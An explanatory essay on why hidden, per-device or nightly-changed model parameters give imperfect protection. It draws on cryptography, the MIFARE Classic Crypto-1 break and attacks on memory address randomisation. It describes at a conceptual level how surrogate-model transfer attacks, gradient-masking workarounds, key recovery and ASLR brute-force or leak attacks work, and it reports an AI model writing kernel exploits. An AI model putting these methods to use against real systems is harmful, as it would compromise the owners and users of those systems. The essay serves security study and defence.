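# Security by diversity and security through obscurity: why hidden or changing model parameters do not give perfect protection

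## Secrets, keys and changing targets

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Someone with a copy of the parameters can take their time working out which inputs will make the model fail. Some owners therefore keep the parameters secret, give each device a different set, or replace the set, for example every night, before anyone has time to study it. Even with these defences, the model is not completely safe.

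Attackers can often do without a machine learning model's parameters, which is part of why hiding or changing them does not give perfect protection. The rest of the explanation comes from cryptography, whose practitioners have argued since the nineteenth century about what a defender can sensibly keep secret and how much protection a secret provides.

### One classifier and its attackers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine learning system err. If the system is a classifier that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, an attacker might start with a photograph of a dog that it labels correctly. Most research lets the attacker alter the picture only slightly. An altered picture x' then counts as an adversarial example for the original x if the classifier mislabels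 x' and D(x, x') ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between two pictures and ε is a small number. D is often the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a person will usually see the same dog in both pictures.

An attacker who knows the parameters can find x' with projected gradient descent, a standard attack. The classifier gives each class a score, and a loss function measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

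Hiding the parameters takes that gradient away, but the attacker can still train or download a similar classifier and run the same procedure on it. This stand-in is a surrogate model, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines as any model whose parameters the attacker can access and on which the attacker builds adversarial examples. The attacker then submits the altered dog picture to the hidden classifier, and if that classifier also gets it wrong, the example has transferred. In the attack that *Defense That Attacks* studies, the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that transfer matters in practice because it removes the need for direct access to the victim model. Examples probably transfer because classifiers trained on similar photographs for the same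 task come to rely on similar features, and so share some of their errors.

Transfer can fail, and the attacker has to choose a surrogate without seeing the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of one obvious criterion, the surrogate's own resistance to attack. The researchers ranked 68 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by how well they withstood a strong attack with full access, then drew one model at random from each tenth of the ranking. A surrogate's robustness did not predict how well its adversarial examples transferred; the correlations, one for each attack method, lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten models, however, a correlation of 0.5 could be noise or a real effect. The subtitle of *Defense That Attacks*, "How Robust Models Become Better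 Attackers", suggests that robustness does help. An attacker who is unsure which surrogate to choose can use several.

Researchers classify attackers by what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, alongside the attacker's goals and capabilities. In slides for NIST, Vassilev divides this knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, but the label covers a wide range: Carlini and colleagues mention attackers with a limited number of queries, attackers who receive the probability of every class or just the winning one, and attackers who also have the training data. A grey-box attacker knows everything except one stated secret. For hidden or changing parameters, the main concern is a grey-box attacker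 who has read the paper describing the defence and lacks only the current parameter values.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence against attackers who do not know about it. Their standard example is gradient masking. Some defences distort the gradient so that it no longer gives a useful direction, which makes the usual attacks fail and the defence look strong. An attacker who knows this recovers a useful direction from queries or from a different loss function. The adversarial examples still exist, and the defence has only made them harder to find by one method.

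### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La Cryptographie Militaire*. One was that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing ...", as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023). By secrecy he meant that of the material part of the system, such as its tables, dictionaries and mechanical apparatus, rather than that of the key. An army has to issue this material to many people, so the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement where one of them takes part, even without treason. Kerckhoffs wanted the key to be short enough to remember without notes and easy for correspondents to change at will. He wanted military schools to teach everything else openly, and he was content for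 neighbouring countries to copy it.

Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Security through obscurity instead relies on attackers not knowing how the system works.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the principle a mathematical assumption. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes throughout that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know it. The better known of his two replies is that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the user of a system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

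His other reply is that a codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the choice of type as part of the key. The secrecy this choice adds can then be measured as entropy, which is the attacker's uncertainty in bits. N bits of entropy correspond to 2^N equally likely values. Three equally likely types of cipher give about 1.6 bits. The key of a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! possible values, or about 88 bits. By this measure, a hidden design is a very short key that its owner cannot easily change.

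Saltzer and Schroeder brought the rule into computer security in 1975 as "open design", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page. Saltzer and Schroeder write that "the design should not be secret" and that protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it before relying on it. They add that it is not realistic to expect a widely used system to stay secret. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies this to models and finds little to gain from a secret design, since an insider can leak the model and anyone who owns a device that runs it can try to reverse-engineer the software.

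Not everyone has accepted this rule. A footnote on the same page of Saltzer and Schroeder records the view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design may raise "the price of penetration, especially the risk of detection". An intruder who has to explore an unfamiliar system makes mistakes, which set off alarms. According to the footnote, people who hold this view generally accept that the mechanism must not depend on the attacker's ignorance. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) criticises obscurity but reaches much the same position. It objects to relying on obscurity as the main protection, not to using it as one measure among many. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) goes further and disputes Kerckhoffs's principle itself, but concedes that people practise obscurity "without any discernible method".

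The footnote already concerns the effort an attack takes, which Saltzer and Schroeder covered in a separate principle, the work factor. Under this principle, a designer compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the likely attacker's resources. A password of four lower-case letters has 26^4, or 456,976, possible values, which would take a person a long time to type but a program only a moment to try. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that the work factor, an idea from physical security, applies only imperfectly to computers. One difficulty is that the calculation covers only the attack the defender thought of, and the attacker may have another.

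### Three grades of protection

Perfect secrecy is the strongest guarantee a cipher can offer. In Shannon's definition, intercepting the ciphertext does not change the probability of any possible message for the enemy. The course text *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* notes that the one-time pad, or Vernam cipher, achieves this. The sender and receiver share a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit where the string has a 1, and they never reuse the string.

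Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for attack and 0 for retreat, and a fair coin decides the key. A ciphertext of 1 comes either from "attack" with key 0 or from "retreat" with key 1. Both keys are equally likely, so seeing the ciphertext doesn't help the enemy guess which order was sent, however much computing power they have. They can learn at most the message's length.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a long correspondence uses up an equally long key. An officer who had to memorize the key could not have used such a system. Kerckhoffs had already accepted that a mathematically indecipherable system was impossible under his conditions, and he asked for one that was indecipherable in practice.

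Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least N operations, with N very large. A 128-bit key, for example, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all would eventually reveal the key, but a machine testing a trillion every second would need about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find it. Gruber observes that most systems in use today get their secrecy this way, provided the attacker does not have a shortcut that is not publicly known, such as a fast method for factoring large numbers.

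That proviso matters, as Shannon showed with the substitution cipher. A device that tries one key every microsecond would need about 3 × 10^12 years to search the 26! keys. (He took 26! to be 2 × 10^26, but it is nearer 4 × 10^26, so the true figure is about double.) Yet people solve these ciphers with pencil and paper. They guess one letter at a time, check each guess against how often that letter occurs in English, and keep it if it fits, so each test rules out a vast number of keys at once. If each test could halve the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough.

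A large number of possible secrets therefore protects a system only when a partly right guess does not help the attacker. A hidden classifier with millions of parameters has far more possible settings than any cipher has keys, but that does not make it safe, because an attacker with a surrogate model may succeed without guessing a single parameter correctly.

The level below computational security only increases the effort an attack takes, and a determined attacker may still make that effort. Kerckhoffs disagreed with people he knew who thought this was enough for an army, though he found their argument plausible at first sight. They argued that wartime orders matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to read is good enough, especially if the army can change its keys whenever it likes. But some messages stay valuable for longer than a day, for instance when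 the commander of a besieged town writes to the army coming to relieve it. The enemy also does not need another three or four hours for each message, because whoever has broken one dispatch can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys at will essential, but also "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign.

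Most cryptography is only computationally secure, so imperfect protection is not by itself a reason to reject a defence for a machine learning model. The defence's value depends on how much work an attack takes and whether the attacker must repeat that work for every target.

### What a defence may keep secret

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to have some secrets. Petitcolas takes it, together with the requirement that the key be changeable, to mean that every secret is a point where a system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues turn this advice into two tests for any value that a machine learning defence is meant to hide. The secret "must be easily replaceable", meaning that an efficient algorithm can generate a new one if the old one leaks. It also "must be nonextractable", meaning that an attacker who can query the system should not be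 able to extract any information about it.

A defence can legitimately keep its random numbers secret if it draws new ones each time it classifies an input and the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A single fixed random vector added to every output is not a legitimate secret, because an attacker can recover it by submitting an input whose correct output is easy to predict and subtracting that prediction from the output returned.

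An ordinary cryptographic key passes both tests easily, but a model's parameters do less well. Making a new 128-bit key only requires drawing 128 random bits, while making new parameters requires training the model again, with all the computing and checking that involves. Parameters also fail the extraction test as worded, because it allows no leakage and every answer the model gives carries some information about the parameters that produced it. How much this matters varies a good deal between defences, since exploiting the leak might take ten million queries against one and a single subtraction against another.

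The tests also leave out the condition that the attacker must need the secret, which cryptographers seldom have to state. An attacker with the wrong 128-bit key can't read any of the encrypted message, but an image made to fool the wrong classifier may still fool the right one.

### Diversity and moving targets

Security by diversity means running variants that behave alike on normal inputs but differently under attack, so that one attack does not work on all of them. Operating systems that load programs at random memory addresses rely on it, and so would cars that each retrain their own vision model. A moving target defence applies diversity over time by repeatedly changing the variant so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Shannon had already suggested something similar when he wrote that a good practical cipher should keep the enemy from a solution or "delay it to such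 an extent that the information is then obsolete".

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) describes a moving target defence by three components: the set of configurations C that the system can take, a timing function T that fixes when it switches, and a movement strategy M that picks the next configuration. For a classifier that its owner replaces every night, C is the set of models that the training procedure might produce, T sets the switch at midnight, and M is the random choice that makes each training run differ from the last. According to the survey, M must be random because an attacker who watches a fixed rotation for long enough can learn it.

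Neither policy needs a hidden design. The owner can publish C, T and M and keep secret only the result of the latest draw, which serves as a key. If that result leaks, the owner loses one variant and can draw another, whereas a leak of a hidden design exposes every copy of the system at once and forces the owner to invent a new design.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) classes randomisation as security by obscurity, along with decoy systems and the hiding of information, because all of them aim to confuse the adversary about the system's internal state. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, consider randomness from a known distribution fully consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. Their division is more useful because it depends on what the attacker still lacks after reading everything available about the defence, which can be checked.

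An owner who picks at random among eight models has a three-bit secret, and an attack that works on only one of them will succeed one time in eight. If a single adversarial example fools all eight, the secret gives no protection against it. The same applies to a model that changes every night. An attacker with a surrogate model has studied the task and photographs like those the owner trained on, and neither changes when the model does. The attack may therefore still work, even though, according to the survey, information from the attacker's reconnaissance should be stale by then. Only measurements on the particular models can show how much of the attack survives the switch.

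## A secret cipher: the MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a plastic card with a chip inside. People hold it against a reader to pass a ticket barrier or open an office door. Philips Semiconductors, later NXP, released it in 1994. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cites NXP's figures of about 200 million cards in use, covering some 85% of the market for contactless smart cards. London's Oyster travel card used the chip, and the Netherlands was planning to use it for a national public transport card, the OV-chipkaart.

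The chip stores data, such as a ticket balance, in sectors with two 48-bit keys each. Before the chip releases any data, the reader must prove that it holds the right key. The chip sends the reader a random number, and the reader returns an encrypted answer that depends on the number and the key. The chip then proves itself to the reader in a similar way. Because the numbers are supposed to be unpredictable, an eavesdropper should gain nothing by recording an answer and sending it again.

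The encryption uses Crypto-1, a cipher that the maker designed and did not publish. The system therefore had two secrets: the algorithm, which was the same in every card and reader, and the keys, which each operator chose for its own cards.

Crypto-1 is very simple. The key fills a 48-bit register. At every clock tick, the bits move along one place, a combination of some of them fills the gap, and a fixed function of 20 of them produces one bit of "keystream". The sender uses the keystream like the random string of a one-time pad, except that Crypto-1 generates the keystream for the whole conversation from 48 secret bits.

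### Reading the algorithm off the chip

Researchers had already recovered several secret ciphers by reverse-engineering software, but Crypto-1 existed only in hardware. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (Nohl, Evans and colleagues, 2008) reports that manufacturers believed attackers with limited money and time could not recover a cipher from hardware.

The researchers, from the University of Virginia and the Chaos Computer Club in Berlin, dissolved some cards in acetone to free the chips. They polished the chips down layer by layer, photographed the six layers through an ordinary optical microscope, and joined the pictures with free panorama software. The chip has several thousand logic gates of only about 70 kinds. Once the researchers had marked examples of each kind, their software found all the others in less than ten minutes.

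The researchers could ignore most of the chip, because a cipher with a 48-bit key would need a 48-bit register and XOR gates (which combine two bits), and they found both in one corner. Nearby was a circuit with an output but no input, which looked like a random number generator. They traced the wires between these gates largely by hand and caught their mistakes with statistical tests. The photographs did not show the order in which the key and the card's identity number enter the register, so they worked that out by watching a card and a reader communicate. They announced their results at the Chaos Communication Congress on 28 December 2007, according to the Virginia group's note *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (UVA SRG, 2008).

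Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University in Nijmegen then worked out the rest of the cipher without opening a chip. They built a device for about €40 that imitates a card, and studied how genuine readers responded to it. They built on the announcement in Berlin, and guessed much of the remaining structure from Hitag2, another NXP cipher whose description was already on the internet, so the exposure of one secret design helped to reveal another.

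According to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, the group found on 7 March 2008 that it could recover the keys themselves. One or two attempts to authenticate with a genuine reader gave enough data for an ordinary computer to recover a key in less than a second. Garcia and colleagues' attacks worked on both the Oyster card and the OV-chipkaart.

### What the 48 bits were worth

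A 48-bit key has 2^48 possible values, or about 2.8 × 10^14. While the algorithm was secret, an outsider who wanted to try them all had to test each one on a genuine chip. Each authentication takes slightly more than a millisecond, so testing every key on one chip would have taken about 9,000 years.

Someone who knows the algorithm can instead record two exchanges between a card and a reader and test keys on faster hardware. Nohl and colleagues programmed Crypto-1 into 64 reconfigurable chips, which could try all 2^48 keys in under 50 minutes. In slides, Nohl (2008) gave the price of such a cluster as $100,000.

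Every additional bit doubles the work. If the same machine could test longer keys at the same speed, a full search would take roughly this long:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | 50 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years |

The last figure is 2^80 times the first, and several billion times the age of the universe. With a 48-bit key, the owner needed the algorithm to stay secret to prevent this kind of search, whereas an owner with a sound cipher and a 128-bit key can publish the algorithm without that worry.

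Crypto-1 was even weaker than its 48-bit key length suggested, because attackers could break it with much less work than trying every key. One weakness was in the card's random numbers. They came from a 16-bit register that restarted from the same state whenever the card powered up and ran through all its values in 0.6 seconds. An attacker who controlled the timing could therefore get the same number every time.

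The cipher also mixed the key with the card's identity number so simply that a table of answers computed for one card would work for all of them. A complete table would fill 1,500 terabytes, but Nohl and colleagues calculated that a compressed form, called rainbow tables, would need only a few terabytes and would let an attacker find a key in minutes. Since an attacker has to compute the tables only once, the researchers thought even attacks on bus tickets might be profitable.

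The attack that took less than a second used a different flaw. The function that produces the keystream reads only every other bit of the register, so an attacker can list candidates for the odd-numbered and even-numbered bits separately, about 500,000 (2^19) for each, and then match the two lists. As with the substitution cipher, a partly right guess helps, so the attacker does not have to try all 2^48 combinations.

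### The dispute over publication

In March 2008 the Radboud group told the Dutch government and NXP what it had found. It planned to publish the details in October, but in July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication. DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reports that NXP's director said the company wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and needed time for extra security measures. NXP told Out-Law, a legal news service, that some customers would need years to change their systems, and that attacks would become easy if tools for them became public.

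The court refused the ban on 18 July. According to a statement by Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), the judge held that freedom of expression covered the article, that society should be able to learn about a product's shortcomings and act on the risks, and that the university had taken due care. In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the court's view that any damage to NXP came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings".

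NXP was probably right that some customers needed years, but that was because the secret was built into the hardware. They would have had the same problem whoever disclosed it.

### Why the algorithm was a poor secret

The algorithm fails both tests for a legitimate secret because it is hard to replace and possible to extract. Replacing it means designing a new cipher and then changing every card and reader. Extracting it took some patience and a microscope, and the maker had shipped more than a billion copies. Kerckhoffs worried that the enemy might capture a codebook in battle, but a card was much easier to get, since any passenger could buy one. Tamper-proofing would not have helped much. Nohl and colleagues point out that it can protect a stored key, but the structure of the circuits remains on the chip, where anyone can photograph it.

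The key is a better secret than the cipher because an operator can replace it by drawing 48 new random bits and writing them to a card. With a sound cipher, the key would be extractable only because it is too short. Crypto-1 also leaks the key, so the hidden design undermined the one secret that the operator could have managed properly.

The damage from a leaked key depends on how the operator assigns keys. If every card has its own keys, the attacker gets only one card. The Radboud group warns on its project page about systems, such as building access, where all cards and readers may share a key. An attacker who recovers that key from one reader has it for every card, and the operator has to rewrite them all. A key shared this widely has much the same weakness as a hidden algorithm.

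Some attacks require neither the secret key nor knowledge of the secret cipher. In a relay attack, one device near the victim's card passes messages to another device at the reader, so the reader behaves as if the card were there. Nohl and colleagues note that no level of encryption prevents this. Garcia and colleagues mention an earlier Radboud attack that read part of a card's memory by making controlled changes to encrypted messages, without the key or a full description of the cipher.

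Secrecy also kept out people who could have improved the design. According to Nohl and colleagues, restarting the random number generator at every power-up was completely unnecessary and even took extra circuitry. They estimate that the space occupied by Crypto-1 and its generator could have held a 64-bit cipher with much better random numbers. The machine that searched 48-bit keys in 50 minutes would have needed about six years to search 64-bit keys. These were basic mistakes that a reviewer could have caught before the first card went on sale, although publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone competent will read it. Customers could not judge the design either, and Schneier argues that companies only build security as good as their customers know to ask for.

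Finally, NXP could not know when it had lost the secret, because nothing in a card or reader shows that someone else has the algorithm. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, found that a 2001 patent application from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese manufacturer of unlicensed compatible cards, appears to describe the Crypto-1 protocol. Schneier also noted in 2008 that a Chinese company was selling a compatible chip. Such a chip has to run the same cipher, so at least one outsider probably knew the algorithm before the researchers did. The secret therefore lasted at most the fourteen years between the card's launch and the published analysis.

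### What the delay bought

There is still a reasonable case for the maker's decision to keep the cipher secret. Secrecy cost almost nothing, and for more than a decade nobody published an attack on the cipher. An attacker who did not know the algorithm faced a search of thousands of years or a reverse-engineering project, and either is a lot of work for a free train ride. In 2008 the chip sold for only €0.50 in small quantities, while cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. If a ticket is worth little and an attack is worth delaying, obscurity can seem worthwhile, and one could argue the same for an AI model hidden behind a query interface. Nohl accepts part of this argument. He writes in his slides that obscurity adds security in the short run, but that the lack of peer review hurts later.

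The card's low price, however, came from its small circuit, and a small cipher does not have to be secret. Crypto-1 takes up about 400 gates. The smallest known version of AES, the modern standard, takes up 3,400, and AES did not exist in 1994. But Nohl and colleagues point to a public alternative, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, which would need about twice the space of Crypto-1. Authentication would take around ten milliseconds instead of one, still fast enough for most uses of the card. The algorithm's designers published it in 1994, too late for the first MIFARE cards but early enough for many later ones.

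NXP gained most from the delay because it could keep selling the same chip. Its customers gained some years without a published attack, but they kept buying cards and readers during that time, which made the eventual replacement more expensive. They did not know they depended on the delay, so they could hardly prepare for it to end. The Radboud group's delay lasted only about seven months, but everyone involved knew roughly when it would end and could add other checks in the meantime.

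Transport operators still had some protection, because their central systems record journeys and can look for cloned cards. Transport for London promised to turn off any clone within 24 hours, but Schneier said this would hurt the passenger whose card had been copied more than the thief. He thought the flaw was far more serious for companies that used the card as an access pass.

Many customers never switched. Teuwen wrote in 2024 that the card was still very popular because replacing the infrastructure remains costly. Manufacturers have fixed the random numbers in some later versions, but they cannot fix the cipher without making new cards incompatible with old readers. Around 2020, Fudan released a version designed to resist every known attack that needs only the card. Teuwen found that it has a hidden backdoor key, and that anyone who knows this key can recover all the other keys on a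 card after a few minutes' access. Older cards had a similar backdoor, with one key common to several manufacturers.

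## Randomised memory addresses in operating systems

Operating systems protect programs by loading their code at a secret place in memory, chosen at random each time a program starts. This secret is far easier to replace than a cipher built into a chip.

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered slots, each holding one byte, or eight bits. A slot's number is its address. A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory. When it starts a subtask, it saves the address of the instruction to return to afterwards.

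Suppose a program sets aside 64 slots for a name that visitors type into a web page, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring slots and can overwrite the noted address. When the subtask ends, the program jumps to whatever address the visitor put there. An attacker who supplies the address of a useful piece of code, such as one that runs any command it receives, can take over the machine. If the address is wrong, the program usually crashes.

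When every copy of a program keeps its code at the same memory addresses, an attacker can look them up in their own copy and use one exploit (an input that takes advantage of a flaw) against every machine. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) prevents this by shifting large blocks of the program's memory by random amounts. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, call it the most successful and widely deployed form of security by diversity. PaX, a security extension for Linux, introduced it in 2000, and Windows and Mac OS followed in 2007. ASLR follows Kerckhoffs's principle because the method is public and only the shifts are secret. However, the secret can be short, and attackers sometimes discover it or find attacks that don't need it.

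### Sixteen bits against a web server

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked the widely used Apache web server on a Linux machine protected by PaX. Apache had no known suitable flaw, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. PaX also stopped the machine from running any code sent by an attacker, so the researchers used code already present in libc, the standard library that every Unix program loads. Libc contains a function called system, which runs any command.

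Addresses on this machine were 32 bits long, but PaX could not randomise every bit. The system allocates memory in pages of 4,096 (2^12) bytes, which fixes the last 12 bits, and PaX left the first four unchanged so that large files would still fit. The library could therefore start in any of 2^16, or 65,536, places. PaX randomised 24 bits of the address of the stack, the area where a program stores data for functions that have not yet finished. The usual form of the attack needs addresses in both areas, so an attacker who has to guess them together faces 40 random bits. The researchers did not have to guess the stack's 24 bits because Apache had left the address of their input on the stack, where their exploit could use it.

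The attack tested each guess by sending a request that made Apache jump to the guessed address of usleep, a library function that pauses the program. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and Apache started another with the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. PaX moves the library as one block, so the address of usleep revealed the address of every other function, including system, and one more request was enough to take over the server.

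In ten runs, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. If the runs needed about the expected number of guesses, the attack made roughly 150 guesses a second.

Thousands of crashes should be easy to notice, and the developers of PaX suggested adding a program to monitor for them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help, because an administrator can hardly diagnose the problem in under four minutes, and a program that shuts the server down lets anyone take the site offline with a few bad requests. If the program reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute without triggering it. But at that speed the attack would take two and a half days on average and cause some 30,000 crashes, so a low limit gives an attentive operator a fair chance to step in.

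### A new layout after every guess

Apache's replacement processes all inherited the same memory layout. Shacham and colleagues proved that drawing a new random layout after every crash would at most double the attacker's work.

Let N be the number of possible layouts, here 65,536. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the average number of guesses is

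(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2 ≈ 32,768.

If the layout changes after every guess, earlier failures tell the attacker nothing, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/N. Call the average number of guesses E. The attacker makes one guess and, with probability 1 − 1/N, is back where they started:

E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E, which gives E = N = 65,536.

Even the fastest possible changes only double the expected number of guesses, however large N is, so they add just one bit of entropy. At the same speed, the attack on Apache would take a little over seven minutes instead of 216 seconds. The attacker can no longer be certain of finishing, since after 65,536 guesses against a changing layout there is still a 37% chance that none has worked. This matters little if the attacker can continue for a few more minutes or try a different server.

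Making the secret longer helps much more than changing it. With four extra random bits, the attack would take sixteen times as long, about an hour. On 32-bit machines, though, Shacham and colleagues saw no practical way to randomise more than 20 bits while programs run.

### Longer addresses, and leaks

They expected 64-bit machines to prevent guessing attacks, because these would have at least 40 address bits to randomise. At 150 guesses a second, searching 40 bits takes more than a century on average, and they thought nobody could run such a search unnoticed.

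Operating systems randomise fewer address bits than expected. *LIPPEN* (2026), a proposal for encrypting addresses in memory, puts present-day ASLR at 19 to 28 bits. At 150 guesses a second, an attacker would need about half an hour on average to find an address with 19 random bits. With 28 bits, the search would take about ten days and cause more than 100 million crashes. Binosi, Carminati and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, measured where Linux, Windows and macOS place things in memory. The entropy of library positions on Linux fell significantly after version 5.18. Some positions were also correlated, so knowing one address narrows the search for another.

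A leaked address can make guessing unnecessary. *HAVE* (2026), a paper on security testing, reports that a blind overflow like the one against Apache failed in all 100 trials with full randomisation and related protections switched on. An attack through a format-string flaw, which makes a program print parts of its own memory, still succeeded about a third of the time, although randomisation slowed it from 9 milliseconds to 71.

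An address can also leak through a service's ordinary replies. Red Hot Cyber's *Google Project Zero Researcher Reveals How to Bypass ASLR on macOS* (2025) describes how this might happen on Apple systems, in services that unpack data from an untrusted sender, repack it and send it back.

Operating systems sometimes leave part of memory unrandomised. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) reports that Linux on 64-bit Arm processors no longer randomises a large region of the memory used by the kernel, the core of the operating system. On many Android phones, the kernel's data appears at a predictable place in that region, so an attacker does not have to guess where the kernel is. Deacon (2026) took up a fix on the Linux kernel mailing list that June.

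Finding such gaps used to take expertise, which was part of the work factor. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Mythos Preview had written attacks on Linux that bypassed the kernel's address randomisation. The company also said that engineers without formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. If so, ASLR still forces an attacker to find an extra flaw, but finding it may take far less effort than it did.

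### Keys, variants and the attacks that cover them

Evans and colleagues have a general model for these defences. A service S has a flaw that the attacker knows and the defender doesn't. The defender draws a random key k from a set K of possible keys and runs a variant, S_k, in place of S. For every normal input x, the variant should behave like the original:

S_k(x) ≈ S(x).

An attack input a of the kind that the defence targets compromises S but must do no harm to S_k. With ASLR, k is the random shift, x might be a request for a web page, and a is an exploit containing the address that worked before the shift. An attacker who learns k can build a new input, a_k, that contains the shifted address and compromises S_k in the same way.

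If an attack works for only one key and the key has N bits of entropy, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^N. But the attacker may be able to build an input that works for many keys. Evans and colleagues call this set of keys W. If all keys are equally likely, the attack succeeds with probability |W| / 2^N, where |W| is the number of keys in W. To be sure of success, the attacker needs a collection of attacks that together work for every possible key, ideally the smallest such collection. The size of the key therefore gives only an upper limit on the attacker's work. Similarly, in machine learning, an adversarial example that transfers between many variants of a model is like an attack that works for many keys.

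Evans and colleagues sort attacks into five classes and ask how much re-randomising (drawing a new key while the service is running) helps the defender against each.

A *circumvention* attack does not depend on anything that the key changes. Mac OS X Snow Leopard, for example, randomised the addresses of its libraries but not those of the stack or the program's own code, so an attacker could use the parts that did not move. Even if the system moves a whole block of memory, the items inside it stay the same distance apart, and an attacker needs only that distance to overwrite a neighbouring item. An attacker can also trick a website into passing commands to its database, which works wherever the code is in memory. Re-randomising does not help against these attacks, because every key in K is in W.

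Herlands, Hobson and Donovan (2014), in *Effective Entropy for Memory Randomization Defenses*, measured how much one fixed section can weaken memory randomisation. They examined 32-bit Linux, which gave different sections of memory between 8 and 19 random bits but left the program itself at a fixed address. The program contains pointers to the other sections and enough fragments of code to assemble an attack, so the scheme provided zero bits of effective entropy against a moderately skilled attacker. Randomising the program's address as well raised this figure, but it fell back to zero when they assumed that a leak had revealed the address to the attacker. They conclude that the least random section often matters more than the average.

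In a *deputy* attack, the attacker gets the target program to turn a into a_k for them. Many defences apply the key while the program is running, so both the key and the code that applies it are somewhere in memory, and the attack works if the attacker can get that code to process their input. A related attack overwrites only the last byte of an address that the program has already stored. Changing the key prevents neither attack, because the program applies the new key in the first, and in the second the rest of the stored address is correct whatever the shift was, so the attacker only has to redirect it to something nearby.

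*Brute force* covers attacks like the one on Apache, where re-randomising adds at most one bit. Evans and colleagues put *entropy reduction* in the same class, because it is guessing with a larger W. For example, the attacker might place 127 instructions that do nothing in front of the harmful code. A jump to any of them leads to the code, so one guess covers 128 addresses, which removes up to seven bits of entropy. A malicious web page can also fill much of the browser's memory with copies of the attack, which is called "heap spraying". A good version of this often works on the first attempt, so re-randomising achieves very little even if it doubles the attacker's expected work.

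A *probing* attack first sends a harmless-looking request to learn something about the key. In one example, the reply runs past its intended end and includes the contents of neighbouring slots, which may hold addresses. Re-randomising helps only if it happens between the probe and the exploit. Since the attacker's software can build the exploit automatically, that gap lasts about two network round trips. Evans and colleagues consider re-randomising that often impractical for most services.

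An *incremental* attack needs many successful probes, each revealing a small piece of the key. Evans and colleagues consider re-randomising most promising against this kind of attack because the probing takes time.

### Four bytes, one at a time

Their example is a different defence, instruction set randomisation. The system scrambles a program's instructions with a random mask when it loads them and unscrambles each one just before running it. Code that an attacker injects is unscrambled too, which turns it into nonsense unless the attacker first scrambled it with the same mask. A four-byte mask has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion.

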